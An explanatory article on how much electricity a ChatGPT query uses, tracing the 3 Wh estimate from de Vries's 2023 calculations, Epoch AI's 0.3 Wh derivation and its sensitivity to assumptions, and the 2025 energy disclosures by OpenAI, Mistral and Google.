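# How much energy a ChatGPT query uses: Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh estimate and the 3 Wh figure

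## Where the 3 watt-hour figure came from, 2009 to 2024

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Each query (one message and its answer) uses electricity in a data centre. For more than two years OpenAI published no figure for how much, so outsiders estimated it. From 2023 the usual estimate was about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. In February 2025, *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, an article by the research group Epoch AI, put a typical query at roughly 0.3 watt-hours. Both numbers are calculated from assumptions, so comparing them requires identifying which assumptions differ and which are closer to real use.

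A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is a million. A 10-watt LED bulb runs for 18 minutes on 3 Wh and for 108 seconds on 0.3 Wh.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model computes each new token from its parameters, billions of numbers set during training. Running a trained model is called inference. Inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A typical AI server in 2023 had eight GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory and fans. The GPUs must fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, but one fetch can serve many users at the same time, so operators process queries together, which is called batching.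 A server that handles queries one at a time still draws much of its full power, so each query uses more energy.

### Ten times a Google search

The 3 Wh figure goes back to Alex de Vries, a doctoral student at VU Amsterdam known for estimating how much electricity cryptocurrencies use. *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a four-page piece published in *Joule* in October 2023, gives two calculations with similar results. The university lists it under comments and letters.

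In one calculation, de Vries multiplied a figure of 0.3 Wh for a Google search by ten and got 3 Wh for an exchange with a language model.

The figure of 0.3 Wh per Google search comes from a company blog post, *Powering a Google search* (Google, 2009). Google wrote the post to rebut claims that a typical search used half the energy of boiling a kettle and emitted 7 grams of carbon dioxide. The company said that each of its servers works on an average query for a few thousandths of a second. Including work done beforehand, such as building the search index, it put the total at 0.0003 kWh per search, or 1 kilojoule (strictly, 1 kilojoule is 0.28 Wh). The post gives no server counts or power readings to check this total against. Four months later, Google's *Energy and the Internet* (2009) repeated the 1 kilojoule figure as the result of its engineers' calculation.

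The factor of ten comes from John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, in an interview with Reuters. Pakistan's Daily Times reprinted the story as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), and The Japan Times also reprinted it (2023). Hennessy said that an exchange with a large language model likely cost ten times more than a standard keyword search. He was talking about money, and the article, which concerns the threat to Alphabet's profits, names expensive chips as the main reason for the higher cost and electricity as a further one. Hennessy also expected the gap to close soon, calling inference costs "a couple year problem at worst".

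De Vries quoted Hennessy accurately, including the word "cost", and then wrote that the remark "suggests" about 3 Wh. But a ratio of costs equals a ratio of energies only if electricity makes up the same share of both costs. The inference is weak on its own, but a second calculation gave almost the same number.

### A count of servers that nobody had seen

The second calculation starts from an estimate of how many servers ChatGPT needed. In February 2023, Patel and Ahmad (2023) modeled what ChatGPT cost to run in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, written for the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. They wanted to know whether Google could afford to answer searches the same way. They assumed 13 million daily users who each received 15 responses, an average response of 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words), and hardware that was idle half the time. They also assumed that the language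 model was the size of OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and "dense", meaning that every parameter is used to produce every token.

From this they derived a need for 3,617 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. At a dollar per GPU per hour the bill came to $694,444 a day, or 0.36 cents per query. De Vries then attached a power rating to the servers, 6.5 kilowatts each, which is what Nvidia's eight-GPU A100 machine draws at full capacity:

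- 13 million users × 15 responses = 195 million responses a day
- 3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = 564 MWh a day
- 564 MWh ÷ 195 million responses = 2.9 Wh per response

In other words, each response occupies one GPU for about 13 seconds, and the server draws a little over 800 watts per GPU.

De Vries wrote "at most, 2.9 Wh per request" because the calculation assumes every server runs at full power around the clock, although the cost model had the machines idle half the time. The figure also leaves out cooling, which "is not included in my article", de Vries told Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*. He said cooling would raise energy use by about 10 percent at Google and by 50 percent in an average data centre, which would bring the figure to about 3.2 or 4.3 Wh. The 2.9 Wh is therefore an upper limit for the servers alone, and only if the assumptions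 about traffic and answer length hold.

Nobody had directly measured ChatGPT's electricity use. Patel and Ahmad called their exercise "a tricky proposition due to several unknown variables" and asked readers to challenge its assumptions.

A blog post from that spring shows how much the result depended on them. xcorr's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2023) estimated that ChatGPT needed an average of 300 servers of the same type in February 2023, a twelfth of the SemiAnalysis number. The difference comes mainly from how much text ChatGPT was assumed to write. xcorr assumed some 1,000 tokens per visit, or about 36 billion tokens a day, while SemiAnalysis's 195 million responses of 2,000 tokens each make 390 billion. The assumed server speeds were similar. xcorr took 1,400 tokens per second per server from a public model of similar size, and the SemiAnalysis assumptions work out at around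 1,250, averaged over the day. Other outside estimates also varied widely. An article from the publisher Cutter cites one study that put ChatGPT's consumption between 1 and 23 million kWh a month, and another that put it at 4 million. De Vries's 564 MWh a day would be about 17 million kWh a month.

The cost model also allows a check of Hennessy's factor of ten in dollars. Morgan Stanley analysts cited in the Reuters story estimated that a Google search costs about a fifth of a cent. At 0.36 cents, a ChatGPT query would cost less than twice as much. The two estimates may well count different things. But the ratio was unsettled even in dollars, and the close match between 3 Wh and 2.9 Wh looks more like luck than independent confirmation.

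### BLOOM, and an all-AI Google

De Vries's chart had three more bars, all higher. Two are for a hypothetical case in which Google answers every search with a language model. SemiAnalysis estimated that this would take 512,821 servers, and the firm New Street Research estimated about 400,000. De Vries calculated that, at 6.5 kW each, the servers would use 80 and 62.4 gigawatt-hours a day, respectively (a gigawatt-hour is 1,000 MWh). Dividing by 9 billion daily searches gives 8.9 and 6.9 Wh per request.

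The 8.9 Wh figure combines two different search counts. Patel and Ahmad sized their servers for 320,000 searches per second, or 27.6 billion a day, which is three times the number de Vries divided by. Dividing by Patel and Ahmad's count gives 2.9 Wh, the same as for ChatGPT, because they scaled up the same cost model. The bar for SemiAnalysis therefore adds no evidence that AI search would need more energy than a chatbot.

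The remaining bar, for BLOOM, is the chart's only measurement of a language model. BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters, trained in 2022 by a large group of volunteer researchers. For *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (2023), Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat ran it on 16 A100 GPUs in Google's cloud for about 18 days and tracked the electricity with a software tool. The machines used 914 kWh and answered 230,768 requests, an average of 3.96 Wh per request.

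De Vries wrote that the 6.9 to 8.9 Wh for an all-AI Google "aligns with" this measurement, although BLOOM's 3.96 Wh is only about half as much. BLOOM's result is closer to the 3 Wh for ChatGPT, and a reader of the chart could easily take it as confirmation of that figure. But the machines running BLOOM were lightly used, with 558 requests an hour, or about one every six and a half seconds, and they processed each request as it arrived, without batching. Luccioni and colleagues found that the machines used about 0.28 kWh even in ten-minute stretches with almost no requests, and that keeping the model loaded in memory accounted for about three quarters of all the energy. That is about 3 Wh of the 3.96 Wh per request, which leaves about 1 Wh for answering it. If the same machines had handled ten times as many requests, keeping the model loaded would have used about 0.3 Wh per request.

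The speed that xcorr quotes for BLOOM supports the same conclusion. At 1,400 tokens per second on one eight-GPU server, a 500-token answer takes around 0.6 Wh, even with the server at full power. Epoch AI later raised the objection about low traffic and the lack of batching explicitly. Luccioni and colleagues had themselves cautioned that their set-up was "one among many". They measured a lightly used research deployment, which is poor evidence about a commercial service with millions of users.

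De Vries described an all-AI Google as a worst case and thought it unlikely. It would use 29.2 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh each) a year, about as much as Ireland. Nvidia could not deliver the half a million servers required at short notice. They would cost about $100 billion, and writing that off over three years would by itself take up most of the profit from Google Search. Patel and Ahmad had said the same scenario was "never going to happen, of course". For a more pragmatic estimate, de Vries used Nvidia's expected 2023 sales of 100,000 servers, which would use at most 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year. He thought this "almost negligible" next to the 205 TWh used by all data centres, though he expected it to grow a great deal by 2027. He was equally doubtful that better efficiency would cancel out the growth, since cheaper computing tends to attract more use.

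### How "at most" disappeared

Within months, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, used the number in *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI may eventually consume a quarter of America's power by 2030*, the IEA put ChatGPT's consumption at roughly 2.9 Wh per request, ten times that of a standard Google search. Gizmodo Australia wrote that the agency "estimates" both numbers, presenting a borrowed calculation as the IEA's own finding.

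In May 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, put the 2.9 watt-hour figure on the first page of the summary of its report *Powering Intelligence*. The report compares "2.9 watt-hours per ChatGPT request" with the energy used by a search, but omits de Vries's "at most". A later chart has the same five bars as de Vries's. EPRI described the comparison as an estimate, and its forecasts do not depend on it, since they apply assumed growth rates to the total load of American data centres. The per-query figure was included to give readers a sense of scale, and it was also the part that journalists could quote.

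The investment bank Goldman Sachs also published the tenfold ratio that spring, and the press could then credit it to several respected institutions. The Star's *Power grab* (2024), a story from the news agency dpa, credited the ratio to Goldman Sachs and EPRI together. Rappler (2024) took "ten times" from Goldman Sachs and the watt-hours from the IEA. The watt-hours in these stories match de Vries's to the decimal, and none of the stories cites a new measurement, though a reader could reasonably conclude that two or three institutions had studied the question and agreed.

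*Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, took more care. Its April 2024 issue reprinted the chart but reported Hennessy's remark as one about cost. It also quoted Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, on an earlier scare in which a French group equated watching half an hour of Netflix with driving 6.4 kilometres. The correct distance was between 9 and 91 metres.

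The figure stayed in use after the conditions it described had changed. On 1 February 2025 the news agency AFP, in TerraDaily's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025), wrote that "every request" to ChatGPT consumes 2.9 Wh, though the number was an upper bound on an average. In March, a month after Epoch AI's article, Trindade Pereira (2025) repeated the number on Euronews, credited it to EPRI, and added that at 9 billion searches a day it would mean almost 10 TWh of additional demand a year. That is slightly too high, because 9.5 TWh is the total consumption and the increase over ordinary search would be 8.5 TWh. Live Science's *Why do AI chatbots use so much energy?*, which cites usage data from July 2025, still has the tenfold comparison in a photo caption. The IEA no longer relies on the figure. In April 2026 its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated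 that answering all conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would use under 4 TWh a year.

### Dividing by a search from 2009

The comparison with a Google search has proved more memorable than the watt-hour figure, probably because everyone knows what a search is, but it is weaker evidence. The search figure was 14 years old when de Vries used it. Full Fact's *How energy intensive is a Google search?*, checking a newspaper column from 2019, had already warned that the number was a decade old and that searches might have become more efficient. Epoch AI notes that the energy per search could also have gone up, since searches may have grown more complex and Google now includes AI-written summaries in its results. A search in 2026 may itself use a language model, in which case the comparison is no longer between two separate things.

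The two figures in the ratio also measure different things. Google's one kilojoule (about 0.3 Wh) is the company's own stated average for a search and includes preparatory work such as indexing the web. The 2.9 Wh is an outsider's upper bound for ChatGPT in early 2023, on chips that Nvidia has since replaced, and excludes training the model, the nearest equivalent to indexing. Better data on ChatGPT cannot fix this mismatch. Dividing Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh by Google's 0.3 Wh suggests that a query uses as much energy as a search, but that result is no better founded than the tenfold one.

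## How Epoch AI reached 0.3 watt-hours in February 2025

Whereas de Vries started from a number of servers, Josh You of Epoch AI started from the calculations needed to write one reply, then estimated how long a GPU would take to do them and how much power it would draw. The Epoch AI article used GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time, as its reference.

A floating-point operation (FLOP), the unit of computing work, is a single addition or multiplication. To produce a token, a model performs about two FLOP for every parameter it uses. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters, called the active parameters. Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum computing rate that the chip reaches in practice.

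The calculation, for a reply of 500 tokens on Nvidia's H100 chip, runs as follows:

- 500 tokens × 2 FLOP × 100 billion active parameters = 100 trillion FLOP (1e14)
- 989 trillion FLOP per second at peak × 10% utilization = about 99 trillion FLOP per second
- 100 trillion ÷ 99 trillion per second = about 1 second of one H100
- 1,500 watts per H100 × 70% of peak power = 1,050 watts
- 1,050 watts × 1 second = 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh

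With batching, the user waits longer than that: one second is only the query's share of the chip's time. As a single formula:

energy in Wh = (output tokens × 2 × active parameters) ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization) × peak watts per GPU × share of peak power ÷ 3,600

The unrounded result is 0.295 Wh. Doubling the tokens or the active parameters doubles it, and doubling the utilization halves it. Ostrovsky's overview for Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, updated in July 2026, still gives the figure from the estimate's first step, about 100 trillion calculations per response.

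### A model of unknown size

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI's size estimate comes from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), which inferred it from the model's speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second per user and charged $10 per million output tokens, while the older GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Smaller models are faster and cheaper to run, and an internal Epoch AI model of serving costs suggested that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. Erdil said this estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

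Epoch AI took the top of that range, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter of the parameters are active. The quarter is also a guess. Mistral's Mixtral models have about 3.6 times as many total parameters as active ones, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion in total and only 37 billion active. With DeepSeek's ratio, a 400-billion-parameter GPT-4o would use under 0.07 Wh per query. If it were dense, with all its parameters active, it would use 1.2 Wh. So 100 billion active parameters is higher than Epoch AI's best guess but well below an upper limit.

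Epoch AI had better data for the reply length. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In about 243,000 conversations up to January 2024, the average prompt had 95 tokens and the average reply 269. Epoch AI assumed a reply nearly twice as long to avoid underestimating the energy use.

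The margin is smaller than it looks because those conversations predate GPT-4o, which writes longer responses. On the difficult prompts used in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), two versions of GPT-4o averaged 594 and 696 tokens. An estimate of 500 tokens seems about right for GPT-4o's answer to a substantial question, but too high for a quick one.

### Ten percent utilization, from the price of Llama

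GPUs run at a small fraction of their peak computing rate when they generate text, because they spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) models the energy used for computation and for memory fetches separately. Its coefficients for the H100 are 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP and 11.68 picojoules per bit fetched. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit parameter takes about 360 times as much energy as one FLOP, which is why batching saves so much energy. Epoch AI's formula has no term for memory traffic, so the utilization figure has to account for it.

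No one outside OpenAI knew how heavily it used its chips, so Epoch AI inferred a typical utilization from prices. Several companies sold access to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, and competition should have kept their prices close to their costs. At full utilization, an H100 working with 8-bit numbers could produce almost 2,500 Llama tokens per second, or 8.9 million an hour. Renting the chip cost about $2 an hour, so a million tokens would cost 22 cents. The companies charged an average of $3.50 per million. Epoch AI concluded that providers needed roughly ten times as many GPUs as they would at full utilization.

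The ratio is in fact 16, which means a utilization of about 6 percent. But the price calculation uses the H100's 8-bit peak, while the energy calculation uses its 16-bit peak, which is half as high. About 6 percent of the 8-bit peak equals about 13 percent of the 16-bit peak. The rounding and the change of precision nearly cancel, so Epoch AI's 10 percent is a slightly conservative estimate.

An advantage of this method is that the inferred utilization includes some idle time, because prices also have to cover the hours when machines have no queries to process. In *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates of AI energy use, Bahi (2026) found that only one of 132 estimates fully counts idle machines.

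The weak point is the assumption that providers make no profit. If they do, utilization is higher and the energy per query lower. Under the same assumption, a 500-token reply from GPT-4o costs half a cent at $10 per million tokens, enough to rent an H100 for nine seconds. At 1,050 watts, that is 2.6 Wh. Epoch AI's estimate of one second therefore implies that OpenAI charged about nine times the cost of renting the chips. That may well be true, but prices alone cannot rule out a figure close to 3 Wh.

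### Power, and the range of results

Epoch AI's figure of 1,500 watts per GPU is based on Nvidia's server with eight H100s, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Cooling and other data-centre loads add 10 to 20 percent.

Epoch AI based the 70 percent on *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, by Patel, Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft Azure (2024). The team ran open models on the older A100 chip under a constant stream of requests, which they meant as a worst case. Power rose to the GPU's rated maximum or beyond while a model processed the prompt, then fell to a steady lower level while it generated the response. Epoch AI read a typical level of 60 to 80 percent from the paper's charts.

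These percentages describe GPUs, but Epoch AI applied them to the whole server and its cooling. GPUs accounted for about 60 percent of server power in Azure's production clusters. Epoch AI's figure may also be somewhat high. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) gives 80 to 90 percent of rated power for reading and 40 to 60 percent for writing, and writing takes most of the time. Azure's real inference clusters peaked at 79 percent of their allocated power, so their average must have been lower. Power matters least of the inputs because it cannot exceed 100 percent of the rated maximum.

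Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Epoch AI's value | Alternative | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 500 | 269, the Chatbot Arena average | 0.16 Wh |
| | | 696, GPT-4o on hard prompts | 0.41 Wh |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion | 0.15 Wh |
| | | 400 billion, a dense model | 1.2 Wh |
| Utilization | 10% | 13%, from the Llama price | 0.23 Wh |
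| | | 6% | 0.5 Wh |
| Share of peak power | 70% | 50% | 0.21 Wh |
| | | 100% | 0.42 Wh |

Epoch AI wrote that other assumptions could lower the result to around 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh. It therefore called 3 Wh "likely an overestimate" but did not rule it out. Reaching 3 Wh takes more than one assumption that raises energy use, such as a dense model with 400 billion parameters and replies of 1,250 tokens.

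### Where the factor of ten comes from

De Vries's 2.9 Wh is 9.8 times Epoch AI's 0.295 Wh. The assumptions behind the two figures allow a rough split of that gap:

- output tokens: 2,000 against 500, a factor of 4
- active parameters: 175 billion against 100 billion, a factor of 1.75
- everything else: a factor of about 1.4

The largest factor is the assumed reply length, which has nothing to do with technical progress. SemiAnalysis had assumed very long replies, and Josh You also named this as the most important difference. With 500-token replies, de Vries's calculation would have given about 0.7 Wh even for the model and chips of early 2023. The two figures therefore don't show that ChatGPT became ten times more efficient in two years.

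The last factor is only 1.4, even though the H100's peak rate is more than three times the A100's (989 against 312 trillion FLOP per second), because the older calculation assumed higher utilization. Writing 2,000 tokens with 175 billion parameters in 13 seconds of GPU time takes about 55 trillion FLOP per second, or 17 to 18 percent of the A100's peak. At 10 percent utilization, the H100 performs 99 trillion, 1.8 times as much. It also draws about 1.3 times as much power in Epoch AI's calculation (1,050 watts against a little over 800), partly because Epoch AI includes cooling and de Vries did not. The H100 therefore does about 1.4 times as much computation for the same energy.

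This split counts output tokens only. According to You, SemiAnalysis also assumed 4,000 input tokens per query, but how its cost model handled them is not public. If it counted them in full, the token factor would be 12 rather than 4, and "everything else" would drop to about 0.5. Epoch AI's hardware assumptions would then be the less favourable of the two.

### Long documents and reasoning models

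The 0.3 Wh estimate leaves out the energy used to process the prompt, which is small for a typed question but not for an uploaded document. Epoch AI estimated about 2.5 Wh for a query with 10,000 input tokens, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages.

Part of this energy use grows in proportion to input length, because every input token passes through the model's active parameters, as every output token does. At 10 percent utilization, 10,000 input tokens would take about 6 Wh, so Epoch AI's lower figure implies that GPU utilization is about three times as high for processing input as for generating output. That is plausible because the whole input is available at once, so GPUs can process thousands of tokens each time they load the parameters from memory.

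The rest comes from attention, the step in which the model relates the input tokens to one another. Ten times as many tokens make a hundred times as many pairs, so the energy used for attention grows with the square of the input length. Total energy rises about 16-fold between Epoch AI's two cases, which suggests that attention accounts for a small share of it at 10,000 tokens and roughly half at 100,000.

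Better methods can avoid much of the quadratic growth, for example by letting each token attend only to a window of nearby ones. Google already offered models that accept one to two million tokens, so Epoch AI was nearly certain that Google had found such a method. It was not known whether OpenAI had done the same. The server also keeps the results of reading a document, so it does not have to repeat all that work for follow-up questions. The 40 Wh figure remains poorly supported because, in October 2026, it was still the only estimate for very long inputs in Bahi's database. For documents of about 10,000 tokens, the database gives a reference value of 2.9 Wh, close to Epoch AI's.

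Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate tokens before they answer, which raises the output side of the formula. Epoch AI put five questions from past chats to several models. GPT-4o wrote 540 tokens on average, while OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o1 wrote 1,374 and 1,392, about 2.5 times as many. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,794. The sample is very small, and Epoch AI called the test a rough sanity check. If o1 has as many active parameters as the article assumed for GPT-4o, a reply of 1,392 tokens would use 0.8 Wh. It is unclear whether o3-mini uses more or less energy per reply than GPT-4o. OpenAI charged 44 percent as much per token for it, which suggests a smaller model, and that could offset the longer replies.

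### Other methods, and a test on open models

The closest thing to a technical critique comes from Microsoft. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) call Epoch AI's figure a "heuristic" estimate based on FLOP. They divided the power of servers with eight or ten H100s by the measured speed of open models running on them, instead of guessing utilization. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For reasoning queries with a median of 5,000 output tokens, the median was 3.91 Wh. *Joule*, which had published de Vries's piece, published the paper in 2026.

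The match with 0.3 Wh is weaker support than it seems, because both calculations use the 10.2-kilowatt server and the 70 percent figure, and two of the Microsoft authors, Choukse and Bianchini, also worked on the Azure power study. Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of computing, so it had an interest in the answer. The 0.31 Wh is also for a shorter reply, with a median of 300 tokens, so per token it is about 1.7 times Epoch AI's figure. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o query from the speed at which users receive text. That estimate was also for 300 tokens, so per token it is more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

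A more direct test is to apply Epoch AI's formula to open models whose energy use is known. Oviedo and colleagues list median values from ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that runs open models under production-like conditions and measures the energy of the GPUs alone:

| Model | Active parameters | Average output tokens | Epoch AI's formula | Measured, GPUs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (dense) | 70 billion | 361 | 0.15 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
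| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 367 | 0.88 Wh | 0.21 Wh |
| Mixtral 8×22B (mixture of experts) | 39 billion | 389 | 0.09 Wh | 0.18 Wh |
| DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | 37 billion | 8,968 | 2.0 Wh | 3.3 Wh |

Including energy for the rest of the server and cooling would roughly double the measured values. The formula would then give about twice the adjusted values for the dense models, but only a third to a quarter of them for the mixtures of experts. The comparison is rough because Mixtral ran with 16-bit numbers and would use less energy with 8-bit ones, while DeepSeek's long replies require more energy for attention and its measurement comes from Nvidia's newer B200 chip, which should have lowered the result. Still, the formula errs in opposite directions for the two kinds of model, probably because different queries in a batch use different experts, so the GPUs have to fetch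 far more parameters than any single token uses.

This matters for the 0.3 Wh estimate because Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o is a mixture of experts, with a ratio of total to active parameters close to Mixtral's. If that assumption is right, counting only active parameters probably makes the estimate too low. Epoch AI started from 400 billion parameters, twice Erdil's central guess, which offsets part of that error.

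## What OpenAI, Mistral and Google disclosed in mid-2025

Companies that run chatbots have meters and server logs, so they don't have to guess at the inputs as outsiders do. OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI, and Google all published figures between June and August 2025. Only OpenAI's figure is about ChatGPT, and OpenAI gave the least explanation of the three.

### Altman's 0.34 watt-hours

OpenAI's figure appeared on 10 June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, a post on chief executive Sam Altman's personal blog that consists mostly of predictions about superintelligent machines. In a two-sentence parenthesis, Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second, and about 0.000085 gallons (0.32 millilitres) of water.

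Peters, in *Sam Altman claims an average ChatGPT query uses ‘roughly one fifteenth’* (The Verge), called the water statistic "unsourced" and got no immediate reply from OpenAI about how Altman had reached his figures. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed "a real number" but noted that Altman had not said whether a query is one exchange or a whole conversation, which model he meant, whether images and uploaded files count, or whether the figure covers cooling and training. Two months later, Google researchers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the same complaint in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, writing that nobody could compare Altman's number with other estimates without a method or a measurement boundary (the list of what an energy figure counts).

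Altman's 0.34 Wh is close to Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, but the two figures may describe different things. Epoch AI's is for a typical text query, whereas an average over all of ChatGPT's traffic would also include long documents, reasoning models and images. If 2 percent of queries came with a 10,000-token document, at Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 Wh each, and the rest used 0.3 Wh, the average would already be 0.34 Wh. Reasoning models and images would raise it further, so if Altman's average covers everything, a typical query probably uses less than 0.3 Wh. If his figure covers only the chips, the full figure is higher. The breakdown Google later published suggests it would be about 1.7 times as high, or 0.6 Wh.

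It is also unclear whether the 0.34 Wh figure came from meters or from a calculation like Epoch AI's. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a page for teachers and students published ten weeks after Altman's post, cites Epoch AI's analysis to dismiss the 3 Wh figure and doesn't mention 0.34 Wh, which is odd if the company had its own measurement. Energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4 "aren't yet published", according to the page, and that line remained after an update in June 2026. Still, Altman had access to the real data, and a number nine times too low would be a serious misstatement. His remark is therefore some evidence against 3 Wh, but it can't be used to check any of Epoch AI's inputs.

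OpenAI does not appear to have published a method since, and the figure is older than GPT-5 and its successors (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026 the Russian site ServerNews, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote in *Конец ESG-эпохи?* (2026) that OpenAI discloses no emissions data and issues no sustainability reports. That may change, because in November OpenAI promised to report on the impact of its data centres, according to Moon's *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* (2026). On 3 December two campaigning organisations filed a complaint with the UN Human Rights Council, asking what information the company has to share (Leitmotiv, *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact*, 2026).

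### Mistral's carbon figure

Mistral published much more, but gave no energy figure in watt-hours. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), dated 22 July, summarises a life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from hardware manufacture to use. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the assessment with support from ADEME, the French ecological transition agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. The assessment covered Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, according to *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials*.

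The study estimates that a 400-token response from Mistral's assistant Le Chat accounts for 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) and 45 millilitres of water. CO2e expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Training the model and running it for 18 months account for an estimated 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Mistral called the study a "first approximation", partly because nobody has published a reliable inventory of what making a GPU involves.

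The energy figure implied by Mistral's 1.14 grams of carbon depends on the carbon content assumed for the electricity. At 57 grams per kWh, typical of France's largely nuclear grid, 1.14 grams corresponds to 20 Wh. At 400 grams per kWh, typical of a grid that burns a good deal of gas and coal, it corresponds to about 3 Wh. Someone could therefore cite Mistral's disclosure to support either the old ChatGPT figure or one about seven times as high.

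Neither conversion is valid. Mistral doesn't say which grids supplied the electricity, only that GPUs often run in regions where power is carbon-intensive. The 1.14 grams also include emissions from manufacturing the servers, so dividing the total by a grid's carbon intensity wrongly counts those emissions as electricity use. The error is largest for a clean grid, where manufacturing makes up more of the total, so the 20 Wh figure is the less believable one. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) names electricity as the main source of emissions over the whole life cycle and manufacturing as a significant share, but gives no percentages.

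The totals can't fill the gap either. Dividing the carbon total by the carbon per response gives about 18 billion responses, but the same calculation for water gives about 6 billion. A response therefore involves nearly three times as much water per gram of carbon as the whole life cycle does, so its mix of electricity, cooling and manufacturing must differ from that of the life cycle.

If all 123 billion parameters of Mistral's model are active, Epoch AI's formula gives 0.29 Wh for a 400-token reply. On a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2e per kWh, that is about 0.12 grams, a tenth of what Mistral reported. Manufacturing may explain part of the gap, and so may idle machines, since a smaller company with less traffic has fewer queries to batch together. Of the three disclosures, Mistral's is the hardest to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, but it doesn't refute that estimate, which is for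 another company's model.

### Google's 0.24 watt-hours

Google's paper, published on 21 August 2025, is the only one of the three disclosures that reports measured energy and explains the measurement. Elsworth and colleagues identified every model behind the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT, including small supporting models that classify and route prompts. They recorded how much power the machines running those models drew and how long each machine was active or idle. They then added the data centres' overhead and divided the total energy by the number of prompts in the same period, which was a day or more.

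For May 2025 they reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt:

- AI chips (mainly Google's own, called TPUs): 0.14 Wh
- the host computers' processors and memory: 0.06 Wh
- idle machines kept ready for peaks and failures: 0.02 Wh
- cooling, power conversion and other overhead: 0.02 Wh

The overhead is small because Google's data centres have an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09. This ratio is total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers, so it would be 1 if there were no overhead.

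The paper also gives a lower figure, 0.10 Wh, to show what a narrower method would have found. Counting only the chips reduces 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, and counting only the most efficient tenth of data centres reduces it further to 0.10 Wh. The second restriction imitates a laboratory benchmark, in which the chips are always busy. Most earlier measurements covered little more than the chips, so they need adjusting upwards for comparison with 0.24 Wh.

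Google's "median" figure is one model's average energy per prompt, not the median energy of individual prompts. Google calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for the model that served the prompt at the 50th percentile.

Suppose a light model averages 0.1 Wh and answers 40 percent of prompts, a medium one averages 0.24 Wh and answers 35 percent, and a heavy one averages 2 Wh and answers the remaining 25 percent. The median prompt goes to the medium model, so the published figure is 0.24 Wh. It would stay at 0.24 Wh even if the heavy model's average rose to 10 Wh. If the light model's share grew to 51 percent, the published figure would fall to 0.1 Wh without any model becoming more efficient.

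Google says it made this choice because a few prompts, those with very many tokens or sent to little-used models, use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave MIT Technology Review the example of feeding dozens of books into Gemini and asking for a detailed synopsis. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*, also quotes Jae-Won Chung, one of the leaders of the ML.ENERGY benchmark, who called the paper "the most comprehensive analysis so far".

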